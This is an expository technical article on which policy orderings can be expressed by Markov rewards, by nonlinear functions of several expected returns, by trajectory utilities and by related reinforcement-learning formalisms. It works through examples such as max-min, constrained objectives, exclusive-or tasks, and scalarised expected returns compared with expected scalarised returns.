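# What objectives built from several expected returns can express, compared with trajectory utilities, reward machines and temporal logic

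## What it means for a formalism to express an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback. In the standard setup, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step and tries to maximize the average discounted sum of its rewards. Many goals take other forms. A designer with a separate reward function for each of three users may want to maximize the lowest of the users' average totals. Another may want a robot never to enter a certain room. A formalism is a way of writing down such goals, and researchers who study expressivity examine which goals a given formalism can express.

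The question grew out of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as a goal.

### Runs, returns and occupancy measures

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a probability distribution over starting states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is memoryless (much of the literature says "stationary") if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and history-dependent if they may also depend on what happened earlier in the run. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the infinite sequence of states and actions in one run. A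 transition is a single step of a trajectory, from a state through an action to the next state.

Take a robot that begins at a dock. At each step there it can stay or leave. Once it leaves it is in the field for good, where the only action is to work. So only three transitions are possible, and we can suppose that staying earns a reward of 1, leaving earns 0 and working earns 4. This is a Markov reward: a number for each transition that depends on that transition alone and on nothing before it. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

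G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards and keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = ½, a robot that stays once and then leaves collects 1 + 0 + 4(¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3.

Most policies can produce many different trajectories, and the expected return J of a policy is the average return over them. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every step at the dock to decide whether to leave, it leaves after exactly k stays with probability 1/2^(k+1), and its return is 2 + 2/2^k. Its expected return is therefore 10/3.

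There is a shorter route to the same number. The occupancy measure of a policy records, for each transition x, how often the agent makes that transition in expectation, with a visit at time t counting as only γ^t of a visit:

m(x) = P(x at time 0) + γP(x at time 1) + γ²P(x at time 2) + …

For three policies at the dock it comes to this:

| Policy | Stay | Leave | Work | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
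| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10/3 |

The last column follows from the three before it. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times the probability that it happens at time t. Multiply by γ^t, add up over all times, and collect the terms that belong to the same transition. (Rewards are bounded and the discounts shrink geometrically, so the order of summation makes no difference.) What remains is

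J = R(x₁)m(x₁) + R(x₂)m(x₂) + …

For the coin-tossing robot that is ⅔(1 + 0 + 4) = 10/3. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) bases its central proof on this decomposition. The first step turns a policy into a vector without using the reward function. The second step is linear and multiplies that vector by a vector of rewards.

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which limits what a designer can express with a Markov reward. The bottom row of the table is one-third of the first row plus two-thirds of the second, so its expected return has to be ⅓·2 + ⅔·4 = 10/3. Any other Markov reward with the same discount factor would also put the coin-tossing policy's expected return exactly two-thirds of the way from that of "always stay" to that of "leave at once". Expected return is not linear in the action probabilities, though. The coin-tossing policy's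 action probabilities are halfway between those of the other two policies, but its expected return is not the midpoint, 3.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the occupancy measures available in a finite environment as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. The expected return of a Markov reward is a linear function on this polytope, so it always reaches its maximum at some corner, and the corners belong to deterministic policies, which give one action probability 1 in each state. An agent maximising a Markov reward therefore never needs to randomise or use memory, a standard theorem set out, for instance, in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026).

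### Three meanings of "task"

We have to decide what a task is before we can ask whether a reward function captures one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the two questions with a story about a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who receives only the rewards Alice writes down.

Alice might simply have one policy in mind and want Bob to end up with it. On this reading Markov reward does very well. Pick any deterministic memoryless policy, pay 0 for the action it prescribes in each state, and pay −1 for every other action. The chosen policy earns 0 and nothing can earn more. Skalse and Abate turn the construction into an exact condition. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if one can write beside each state a non-empty list of permitted actions, so that the set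 contains just the policies that keep to the lists. (This needs "optimal" to mean optimal from every state. Judged from the starting state alone, policies that differ only in places they never visit always tie.)

The condition also implies that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If the mixture is optimal, all three actions are optimal, so always playing rock is optimal too.

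Alice might instead have a set of acceptable policies in mind and be indifferent among them. Abel and colleagues, who considered only deterministic policies, distinguished two ways for a reward function to capture such a set. In the strict version, all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse. In the looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward function can capture this set in the strict version. Some acceptable policy uses each action in each state, so both actions would have to be optimal in both states, which would make the excluded policy optimal too. In the looser version, Alice can capture the set by giving the second action a slightly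 lower reward in each state.

In the most demanding case, Alice might rank all the policies from best to worst. Abel and colleagues allowed partial rankings, which leave some pairs of policies unranked. They also studied rankings of trajectories of a fixed length, which let Alice express preferences like "reach the goal within thirty steps, or failing that, reach the halfway point within twenty".

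Their main theorem is that for acceptable sets, policy rankings and trajectory rankings alike, there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. The acceptable policies are always-left, always-right, always-up and always-down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so aimless wandering is optimal too. In a DeepMind article on the paper, the same researchers give another example, which is to go all the way round the grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, but a reward that depends only on the current transition can't reflect that. The smallest interesting case has only two states, and the task is to take different actions in them, which is a version of the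 logical exclusive-or.

Another example from the paper is weaker. Alice accepts only one policy, and a second policy differs from it only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same expected return under any reward function, so no reward function can express Alice's preference for the first. This is hard to count as a flaw of Markov reward in particular, because any formalism that judges policies by what happens in their runs fails in the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) revisits both this case and the exclusive-or one.

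The theorem is an existence claim and does not hold for every finite environment. An environment with one state and two actions has two deterministic policies, and Alice can make either or both optimal by rewarding the right actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it informally describes it as holding "for any finite Markov controlled process", meaning any finite environment.

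Abel and colleagues give a procedure for deciding whether rewards can express a given task in a given finite environment. Expected return is linear in the rewards, so once the policies' occupancy measures are known, each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard linear program then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. For acceptable sets, it is enough to compare the good policies with those that differ from them by a single action. They tested 200 randomly drawn acceptable sets per setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, so the failures are not confined to hand-built examples. The share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike, though Abel and colleagues warn that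 such trends may be peculiar to the environments they chose.

### Why compare whole rankings, and what it costs

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of formalisms. Like Skalse and Abate, it defines a task as a policy ordering, which is a complete ranking of policies with ties allowed. Both papers give much the same practical reason. In large problems, such as controlling a robot, training rarely finds the best policy. It finds one that is better than the others it tried, so the objective has to rank mediocre policies correctly as well as excellent ones. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not determine whether walking into the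 fire is worse than standing still forever.

Subramani and colleagues add two more theoretical reasons. First, an ordering contains strictly more information than an acceptable set, so orderings reveal every difference between formalisms that sets reveal. Second, decision theorists have long asked which preference orderings a utility function can represent, so asking the same of reward functions keeps the study of reward functions connected to decision theory.

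A measure this fine also registers differences that may not matter. In the dock example, a memoryless policy is just the probability p of leaving at each step. As p goes from 0 to 1, the occupancy measure moves steadily along the straight line from "always stay" to "leave at once". A linear function on a line can only rise, fall or stay level, so Markov reward can express exactly three orderings here: more leaving is better, less leaving is better, or all policies are equal.

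Suppose the designer thinks that leaving at once is best and that all other policies are equally bad. No Markov reward can express that ordering. But a Markov reward can express "the more leaving the better", which has the same sole optimum, so it would work just as well for a designer who cared only about the optimum. The inexpressible ordering is arguably worse to train on, because it ranks a robot that leaves 99 per cent of the time no higher than one that never leaves. More generally, for any deterministic memoryless policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, so many of the gaps between formalisms disappear when only the optimum matters. The remaining gaps involve goals whose best policy requires randomness or memory. Proving that one formalism can express an ordering that another cannot doesn't show that anyone should want that ordering.

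### When one formalism can express another

Subramani and colleagues use "objective" to mean anything that produces an ordering of policies in a given environment. The numbers behind the ordering do not matter. At the dock, rewards of 1, 0 and 4 for staying, leaving and working produce the same ordering as rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Abel and Ho borrow terms from linguistics, calling the reward function syntax and the preference over policies its meaning, so two reward functions can have the same meaning.

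Write Ord_X(E) for the set of all orderings that formalism X can produce in environment E. Then X can express Y when

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E.

X can express Y if, in every finite environment, every ordering expressible in Y is also expressible in X. If X can express Y and Y can express Z, then X can express Z. Two formalisms are equally expressive if each can express the other. For formalisms in practical use, it is quite common that neither can express the other.

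A single ordering in a single environment, however contrived, is enough to prove that X cannot express Y. A positive result has to cover all finite environments, but the designer may write a new objective for each one, with full knowledge of how that environment works. This freedom matters because, as Abel and colleagues had already proved, there are tasks that a Markov reward can capture in each of several environments separately, but that no one reward function captures in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a more natural example, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. The list differs between environments, and no single ordinary reward function works for all of them, but the instruction still counts as expressible by the definition above.

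The discount factor is part of the objective here, so the designer may choose it as well, whereas Abel and colleagues mostly treated it as fixed by the environment. The orderings cover only memoryless policies, including randomised ones. Subramani and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that common learning algorithms such as Q-learning produce memoryless policies. If X cannot match some ordering of the memoryless policies, it also cannot match any ordering of all policies that contains it. But a match on memoryless policies may not extend to all policies, and some of the most striking successes do not. The definition also doesn't take into account how long an objective is to write down or how hard it is to optimise.

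Subramani and colleagues apply this relation to 17 formalisms, which makes 17² = 289 ordered pairs if one includes each formalism paired with itself, and they settle every pair. Five families matter most for the question of what functions of expected returns can do:

- Markov reward ranks policies by J, the expected discounted sum of one number per transition.
- An outer-nonlinear objective computes one or more expected returns, each from its own reward signal, and then applies a function f to the results, so that policies are ranked by f(J₁, …, Jₖ).
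- A trajectory utility gives every whole trajectory a number, by any rule at all, and ranks policies by the average of that number.
- A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the run as it unfolds and changes which reward function applies.
- Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language of formulas, each true or false of a trajectory, and it ranks policies by the probability that the chosen formula comes out true.

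The remaining formalisms include the long-run average of reward per step, rewards with an extra term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, and several deliberately abstract ones. The most abstract is an arbitrary ranking of policies. It can express all the others by definition, but nobody proposes to optimise it directly.

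## Objectives computed from expected returns

A designer whose goal no Markov reward can express can still work with expected returns, by combining them in a nonlinear way. Suppose the designer chooses k reward signals R₁, …, Rₖ and one discount factor, so that every policy π has a vector of expected returns (J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)). Subramani and colleagues define three ways of turning such vectors into a policy ordering:

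- A function of one expected return. There is only one signal, and a policy's score is f(J(π)), where f is any function from real numbers to real numbers.
- A real-valued function of several expected returns. A policy's score is f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)), a single real number.
- An arbitrary ranking of vectors. The designer ranks all vectors of k numbers directly, ties allowed, and each policy takes the place of its vector.

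The function f need not be continuous or increasing. The definition of a ranking of vectors follows Skalse and Abate, who allow rankings with no best policy and even rankings that prefer a policy with a lower return on every signal. Ranking the vectors directly is more expressive than scoring them, because every score produces a ranking, but no real-valued score can in general reproduce a strict order of priority among signals.

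### Four common objectives

Imagine a delivery robot that serves two users. It picks one of three routes at the start and earns no rewards afterwards, so the discount factor makes no difference. Route A is worth 9 to the first user and 1 to the second, route B is worth 5 and 4, and route C is worth 3 and 8. Skalse and Abate define four objectives that a designer could use here:

- Max-min ranks policies by their lowest expected return: f = min(J₁, …, Jₖ).
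- Threshold counting sets a threshold cᵢ for each signal, and f is the number of signals for which Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ.
- Constrained maximisation makes J₂ as large as possible provided that J₁ reaches a threshold c. Policies that miss the threshold rank below all those that reach it, in order of J₁. As a formula, f = J₁ if J₁ < c, and f = c + J₂ − b otherwise, where b is the lowest J₂ of any policy.
- Lexicographic priority compares J₁ first and uses J₂ only to break ties. So π ranks above π′ if J₁(π) > J₁(π′), or if J₁(π) = J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

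(The published definition of threshold counting has its inequality backwards, but the proof about it uses the version given here.) With all thresholds set at 4, the three policies that always take the same route score as follows:

| Policy | J₁ | J₂ | Sum | Max-min | Thresholds reached | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
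| Always C | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Max-min gives the order B, C, A, from best to worst. Threshold counting puts B first and ties A and C. Constrained maximisation gives B, A, C, and lexicographic priority gives A, B, C. The plain sum, which a Markov reward can express, gives C, A, B.

Route B is first under three of these objectives but last under the sum, and no weighting of the sum puts it first. If the first user's return has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the totals for A, B and C are 1 + 8w, 4 + w and 8 − 5w. B beats A only if w is below 3/7, and it beats C only if w is above 2/3.

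Max-min and threshold counting have kinks or jumps, which are awkward for training methods that follow a gradient, so Skalse and Abate also give smooth versions. Their smooth max-min is an average of the expected returns in which lower returns get more weight:

f = (J₁e^(−αJ₁) + … + Jₖe^(−αJₖ)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + … + e^(−αJₖ))

A large α brings this close to the minimum, and an α near 0 brings it close to the ordinary average. However, the smoothing can penalise the robot for doing more for the second user. With α = 1, a policy worth 1 to the first user and 5 to the second scores about 1.07, while a policy worth 1 to the first and 9 to the second scores about 1.003.

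### What a function of one expected return adds

If f is strictly increasing, applying it to a single expected return does not change the ranking of policies, because f(J(π)) > f(J(π′)) exactly when J(π) > J(π′). If f is only weakly increasing, it can turn a strict preference into a tie where it is flat, but it cannot reverse one, and any policy that maximises J still maximises f(J).

In the dock example, the robot's expected return rises with its probability of leaving at each step, from 2 if it always stays, through 10/3 if it leaves with probability ½, to 4 if it leaves at once. Let f be 1 for expected returns of at least 10/3 and 0 for lower ones. Policies that leave with probability ½ or more then tie for best, and all others tie for worst. This is not one of the three orderings that Markov reward can express at the dock, so the step function counts as a gain in expressivity, even though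 it only removes distinctions that expected return already made between policies.

The function f can reverse a comparison only if it decreases somewhere. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose using such a function to make agents gather enough of a resource and then stop, so that other agents aren't left short. Their function is −|ω − G|, where ω is the target and G is the total discounted reward of a run. They point out that just making the utility function less steep would not work, because the agent would still try to maximise it.

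A designer can apply the same function to an expected return. With a target of 3, the dock robot scores −1 if it always stays, −1 if it leaves at once, and −1/3 if it tosses a coin at each step to decide. The best policy is to leave with probability 1/3 at each step, which gives an expected return of exactly 3. Under any Markov reward, one of the two deterministic policies would do at least as well as this random one.

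A function f of a single expected return must give the same score to any two policies with the same expected return. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants it to commit to one route, no matter which, rather than choose at random. Whatever rewards the three routes have, some random choice has the same expected return as a committed one. If two of the rewards are equal, a coin toss between those two routes has the same expected return as either one. If all three differ, some random choice between the routes with the highest and lowest rewards has the same expected return as the middle route. In both cases f gives a committed robot and a random one the same score. Subramani and colleagues use this argument to show that functions of one expected return cannot express everything that rewards with an extra term for the action probabilities can. With a second reward signal and the numbers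 in the table, every way of randomising among the three routes has a different pair (J₁, J₂), so a function of both returns can distinguish them all.

### The exclusive-or ordering

A non-monotone function of one expected return can express the exclusive-or task, which Abel and colleagues used to show a limit of Markov reward. The version that Subramani and colleagues work through has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, x and y. Both actions take the agent to the other state, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. The designer wants the agent to take different actions in the two states. If xy stands for the policy that takes x in state 1 and y in state 2, then xy and yx should tie, xx and yy should tie, and the first pair should rank above the second.

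At every step the agent is equally likely to be in either state. With γ = ½, the discounted number of steps is 2, of which one falls in each state on average. The expected return of xy is therefore R(1,x) + R(2,y), and the other three work the same way. Now try to find a Markov reward that gives the desired ordering:

- xy has to beat xx, so R(1,x) + R(2,y) > R(1,x) + R(2,x), which means R(2,y) > R(2,x).
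- yx has to beat yy, so R(1,y) + R(2,x) > R(1,y) + R(2,y), which means R(2,x) > R(2,y).

These contradict each other because J(xy) + J(yx) = J(xx) + J(yy) for every reward function, so xy and yx cannot both have higher expected returns than xx and yy. Changing the discount factor does not help, because it only multiplies all four expected returns by the same constant. Adding a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities does not help either. For deterministic policies, such a term has one value wherever the agent takes x and another wherever it takes y, so it works like an extra reward for each action, and the same contradiction follows.

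The absolute value solves the problem. Let R(1,x) = R(2,y) = 1 and R(1,y) = R(2,x) = −1:

| Policy | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | J | Absolute value of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| yx | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| xx | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| yy | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The objective also ranks randomised policies sensibly. If the agent takes x with probability p in state 1 and with probability q in state 2, then J = 2(p − q) and the score is 2|p − q|, so a policy scores higher the more its probability of taking x differs between the two states.

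The contradiction for Markov reward depends on the states available to the designer. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that later work resolved one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples by constructing a different state.

### When one Markov reward is enough

Some objectives with several reward signals are equivalent to a single Markov reward. If a policy's score is the weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ, the designer can express the same objective by rewarding each transition with w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists this equivalence among its examples.

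Skalse and Abate proved that there are no other cases. Suppose that an objective computed from J₁, …, Jₖ gives the same policy ordering as some Markov reward R with the same discount factor. Then some weighted sum of R₁, …, Rₖ gives that ordering too. (The economist John Harsanyi had proved a similar theorem about combining the preferences of individuals.) In outline, with J = R·m and Jᵢ = Rᵢ·m for a policy with occupancy measure m, the proof goes like this:

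1. The objective depends only on the vector (J₁, …, Jₖ), so two policies with the same vector tie. Since R gives the same ordering, they also have the same J.
2. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the polytope of occupancy measures. One can therefore move a short distance from it, in any direction within the flat space that the polytope occupies, and arrive at the occupancy measure of another policy.
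3. Move in a direction d that leaves every Jᵢ unchanged, which means that Rᵢ·d = 0 for every i. By step 1, J doesn't change either, so R·d = 0.
4. So R is zero along every available direction in which R₁, …, Rₖ are all zero. By a standard fact of linear algebra, R must then be a weighted sum of R₁, …, Rₖ along the available directions. Hence J = w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ + a constant, and the constant has no effect on the ranking.

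Skalse and Abate's version of step 2 assumes that one can move in every direction from any policy's occupancy measure. This assumption is false for deterministic policies, whose occupancy measures are at corners of the polytope, but the proof needs only one policy for which it holds.

The theorem depends on randomised policies. If the delivery robot had to commit to one route, a reward of 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A would reproduce the max-min ranking. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C, its expected returns are 6 and 4.5. Max-min ranks this policy above all three single-route policies, whose lowest returns are 1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. No Markov reward can rank the coin toss above both A and C.

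The theorem also assumes a fixed discount factor, but changing it would make no difference for the delivery robot or the exclusive-or task. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the designer can choose both the discount factor and the rewards.

With two signals, a weighted sum amounts to a fixed rate of exchange: one unit of J₁ is always worth the same amount of J₂. None of the four objectives has a fixed rate, so Markov reward can express them only in degenerate cases, which Skalse and Abate identify:

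- Max-min is expressible if one signal has the lowest expected return under every policy, because then the other signals never matter. Otherwise the objective depends on one signal for some policies and on a different signal for others.
- Threshold counting is expressible only if no signal has policies on both sides of its threshold, in which case all policies tie. As one policy changes gradually into another, its expected return under a Markov reward passes through every value in between. A Markov reward that distinguishes any two policies therefore distinguishes infinitely many levels, and a count of k thresholds has at most k + 1.
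- Constrained maximisation is expressible if no policy reaches the threshold, if every policy reaches it, or if the two signals rank all policies identically. In any other case the reward would have to agree with R₁ below the threshold and with R₂ above it. Expected return is linear, so it cannot change direction partway.
- Lexicographic priority is expressible unless at least two signals matter, meaning that neither ties all policies and that their rankings are neither identical nor exact opposites. If R₂ has any weight at all, a large enough gain in J₂ outweighs a small enough loss in J₁. If it has none, it cannot break ties. (With only finitely many policies, a sufficiently small weight would do.)

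The exception for max-min is slightly too narrow. Suppose the second signal is always twice the first, and expected returns can be positive or negative. Neither signal always has the lowest expected return, but the smaller of J₁ and 2J₁ rises whenever J₁ does, so R₁ alone gives the max-min ranking.

### Acceptable policies as bounds on several returns

A designer who only wants to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones doesn't need a full ranking. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asked when lower bounds on several expected returns can separate them. The designer lists finitely many good policies and finitely many bad ones, then looks for reward signals R₁, …, R_d and bounds c₁, …, c_d such that every good policy meets all the bounds and every bad policy misses at least one. This resembles threshold counting, except that it only distinguishes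 policies that reach every threshold from those that don't.

Two signals are enough for the exclusive-or task. Miura's first signal gives 1 for action y and the second gives −1, both give 0 for x, and the lower bounds on their expected returns are 2 and −8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps in the alternating environment above is 10, so the expected return on the first signal is 0 for xx, 5 for xy and yx, and 10 for yy. The first bound excludes xx. The second signal is the first with its sign flipped, so its bound limits the first signal's expected return to at most 8, which excludes yy. Together, the two bounds define a band on a single expected return. A function of that return that equals 1 inside the band and 0 outside would express the same task, and it is non-monotone, like the absolute value.

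Each bound on an expected return keeps the occupancy measures on one side of a hyperplane. One signal is enough exactly when a single hyperplane can separate the good policies from the bad, which is possible if and only if no mixture of good occupancy measures equals a mixture of bad ones. In the exclusive-or task, one signal fails because the midpoint between xy and yx is also the midpoint between xx and yy. If the designer can use any number of signals, the requirement is only that no bad policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of good ones. The designer can then exclude each bad policy with a separate hyperplane, so they never need more signals than there are bad policies.

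Deterministic policies satisfy the weaker condition as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never a mixture of other points in the polytope. For example, the condition holds for Abel and colleagues' task "always move in the same direction" if the robot might start in any cell of the grid.

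However, the number of signals can become unmanageable. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, though one bound will often exclude many bad policies at once. Miura gives no algorithm for checking the conditions. Bounds also can't exclude mixtures of acceptable policies. If two policies meet all the bounds, so does any policy whose occupancy measure is a mixture of theirs. A designer who would accept route A or route C, but not a coin toss between them, can't express this preference with lower bounds, but can with a function of J₁ and J₂ that equals 1 at (9, 1) and (3, 8) and 0 everywhere else.

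### Balance between objectives

Balance is the clearest example of something a Markov reward cannot express. Suppose the delivery robot maximises a weighted sum of the two users' returns, with weights of 7/13 for the first user and 6/13 for the second. Always taking A and always taking C then both score 69/13, or about 5.3, and so does every random choice between them. If the first user's weight is any higher, always taking A is the only optimal policy, and if it is any lower, always taking C is.

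Under max-min, the only optimal policy takes A with probability 5/13 and C with probability 8/13. It gives each user an expected return of 69/13, whereas the best committed policy, always B, gives the worse-off user 4. The Markov reward with weights 7/13 and 6/13 also makes the balanced policy optimal, but policies that ignore one of the users are equally good under that reward.

Constraints lead to the same difficulty. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that starts in a left or a right state and receives two reward signals, a main one and a second one. Only immediate rewards count (γ = 0), and the expected return on the second signal must be at least 0. In the left state, staying earns 0 on both signals, while moving right earns 1 on the main signal and −1 on the second. In the right state, every action earns 1 on both.

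Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability ¾. If it always moves right, its expected return on the second signal is −½, which breaks the constraint. If it always stays, it meets the constraint but earns only ¼ on the main signal. Its best policy is to stay with probability 2/3, which earns ½ on the main signal and exactly 0 on the second.

The two signals can be merged into one reward by adding λ times the second to the first, but no value of λ makes the optimal policies for this reward exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. When λ is below 1, moving right is the only optimal choice on the left, and when λ is above 1, staying is. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including those that break the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that merging fails whenever no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, because the merged reward still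 has a deterministic optimal policy.

An objective computed from expected returns may require an agent to randomise, but it never requires memory. Skalse and Abate suggest, as another intuition for why max-min cannot be expressed, that the best action may depend on how much reward each signal has already given, so that the optimal policy needs memory. This is not right for the minimum of expected returns. For any history-dependent policy, let m(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, and m(s) its expected discounted number of visits to s. The memoryless policy that takes a in s with probability m(s,a)/m(s) has the same occupancy measure. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by showing that the expected visits under both policies satisfy the same system of linear equations, which has only one solution. Every signal therefore has the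 same expected return under both policies.

Max-min balances only average returns. The delivery robot's best policy gives both users about 5.3 in expectation, but on any given run they receive either 9 and 1 or 3 and 8.

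## Utility of the average or average of the utilities

A designer who wants both users to do well on every run can reverse the order of the calculation, taking the minimum of each run's returns first and averaging over runs afterwards. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several reward signals, a function that turns a vector of returns into one number is a utility function, u, and applying it is "scalarising" the vector. If G = (G₁, …, Gₖ) is the vector of returns from one run, and E[ ] is the average over the runs that a policy produces, there are two criteria:

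- The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average, u(E[G]).
- The expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of the utilities, E[u(G)].

Max-min and the other objectives computed from expected returns are SER criteria, because E[G] is the vector of expected returns (J₁, …, Jₖ). ESR is a kind of trajectory utility in which a run's utility depends only on its returns.

### The coin and the split

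Suppose the delivery robot has two new policies. Under "coin", it tosses a fair coin at the start of each run and serves only the winner, so the returns are (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. Under "split", the returns are always (4, 4). The utility is the lower of the two returns.

| Policy | Average returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Split | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

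SER favours the coin policy and ESR favours the split. On each run of the coin policy, one user gets nothing, but the averages don't show this because it is not always the same user.

SER and ESR are the same objective when the utility is a weighted sum of the returns, because E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂]. For example, a run of the coin policy has utility 10w₁ or 10w₂, which averages 5w₁ + 5w₂, the same as the utility of the average return (5, 5). A single Markov reward can express this objective.

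For many nonlinear utilities, Jensen's inequality determines which value is larger. A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is never below the same mixture of its values at those points. The minimum is concave, and for any concave utility

u(E[G]) ≥ E[u(G)],

so a policy's SER is at least as high as its ESR. For a convex utility the inequality points the other way. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give an example with the convex utility G₁² + G₂². One lottery yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance, and another yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Under SER the first lottery wins by 18 to 12.02, but under ESR the second wins by 19.4 to 19. Both lotteries are worth more under ESR, as Jensen's inequality requires, but the second gains much more because squaring magnifies its rare return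 of 10. The inequality compares two values of one policy. Whether the ranking of two policies changes depends on how much each of them gains or loses.

The names SER and ESR come from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). In its example, an agent can either gamble on reaching a state that gives rewards of (3, 0) at every step or one that gives (0, 3), or go to a state that always gives (1, 1). The utility is the product of the two returns. With γ = ½, the gamble scores 2.25 under SER and 0 under ESR, while the safe choice scores 1 under both.

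The survey reported no known work on such problems that used ESR. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, proposed what they believed was the first method for it. Their agent gathers fish and wood for a feast, and it takes two units of wood to grill one fish. A policy that gathers only fish or only wood, with equal chance, does well under SER but never produces a meal, so its ESR is 0. Under SER, an agent may need memory if it has to act deterministically, but not if it can randomise. The example shows that under ESR it may need memory even if it can randomise. With five steps left and two fish in hand, the agent should get wood, but with no fish it should keep fishing for another step or two. Later work includes Peng, Tian and Fain's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, which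 gives a method for ESR with provable approximation guarantees.

### From one run to many

The usual advice is to choose SER if a policy will run many times and ESR if it will run once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) and Hayes and colleagues both give roughly this advice. But "many" is vague, and SER is exact only in the limit of infinitely many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, argue that most applications need good performance over a few runs, or just one.

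In an earlier paper, *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) defined an objective for any number of runs. Let Ḡₙ be the average return vector over n independent runs of a policy. The objective is then

E[u(Ḡₙ)],

where the outer average is over all the ways that the n runs could turn out. With n = 1 this is ESR. As n grows, Ḡₙ settles down to E[G], and if u is continuous the objective tends to SER. (Mutti and colleagues apply their function to the share of time that the agent spends in each state, which amounts to having one reward signal per state.)

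For the coin policy, we can work out the value exactly. If the first user wins H of the n tosses, the average returns are 10H/n and 10(n − H)/n, and the lower of them is 10/n times the smaller number of wins. So we need the average of the smaller number of wins. With 15 tosses, that number can be anything from 0 to 7. It equals k in C(15, k) of the sequences in which the first user wins less often, where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 15, and in equally many sequences in which the second user does. Its average is

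(1·15 + 2·105 + 3·455 + 4·1,365 + 5·3,003 + 6·5,005 + 7·6,435) / 16,384 = 5.929,

so the objective is 10 × 5.929/15 = 3.95, just below the 4 that the split always earns. With 16 tosses, the average smaller number of wins is 421,328/65,536 = 6.429, and the objective is 10 × 6.429/16 = 4.02. The coin therefore overtakes the split at n = 16.

For even n, the value simplifies to 5(1 − q), where q is the probability that the two users win equally often. For odd n greater than 1, the value is the same as for n − 1.

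The number 16 depends on the utility function. If the designer multiplies the two average returns instead of taking the lower one, the split is worth 16 and the coin is worth 25(1 − 1/n), so the coin is already better at n = 3, where it is worth about 16.7.

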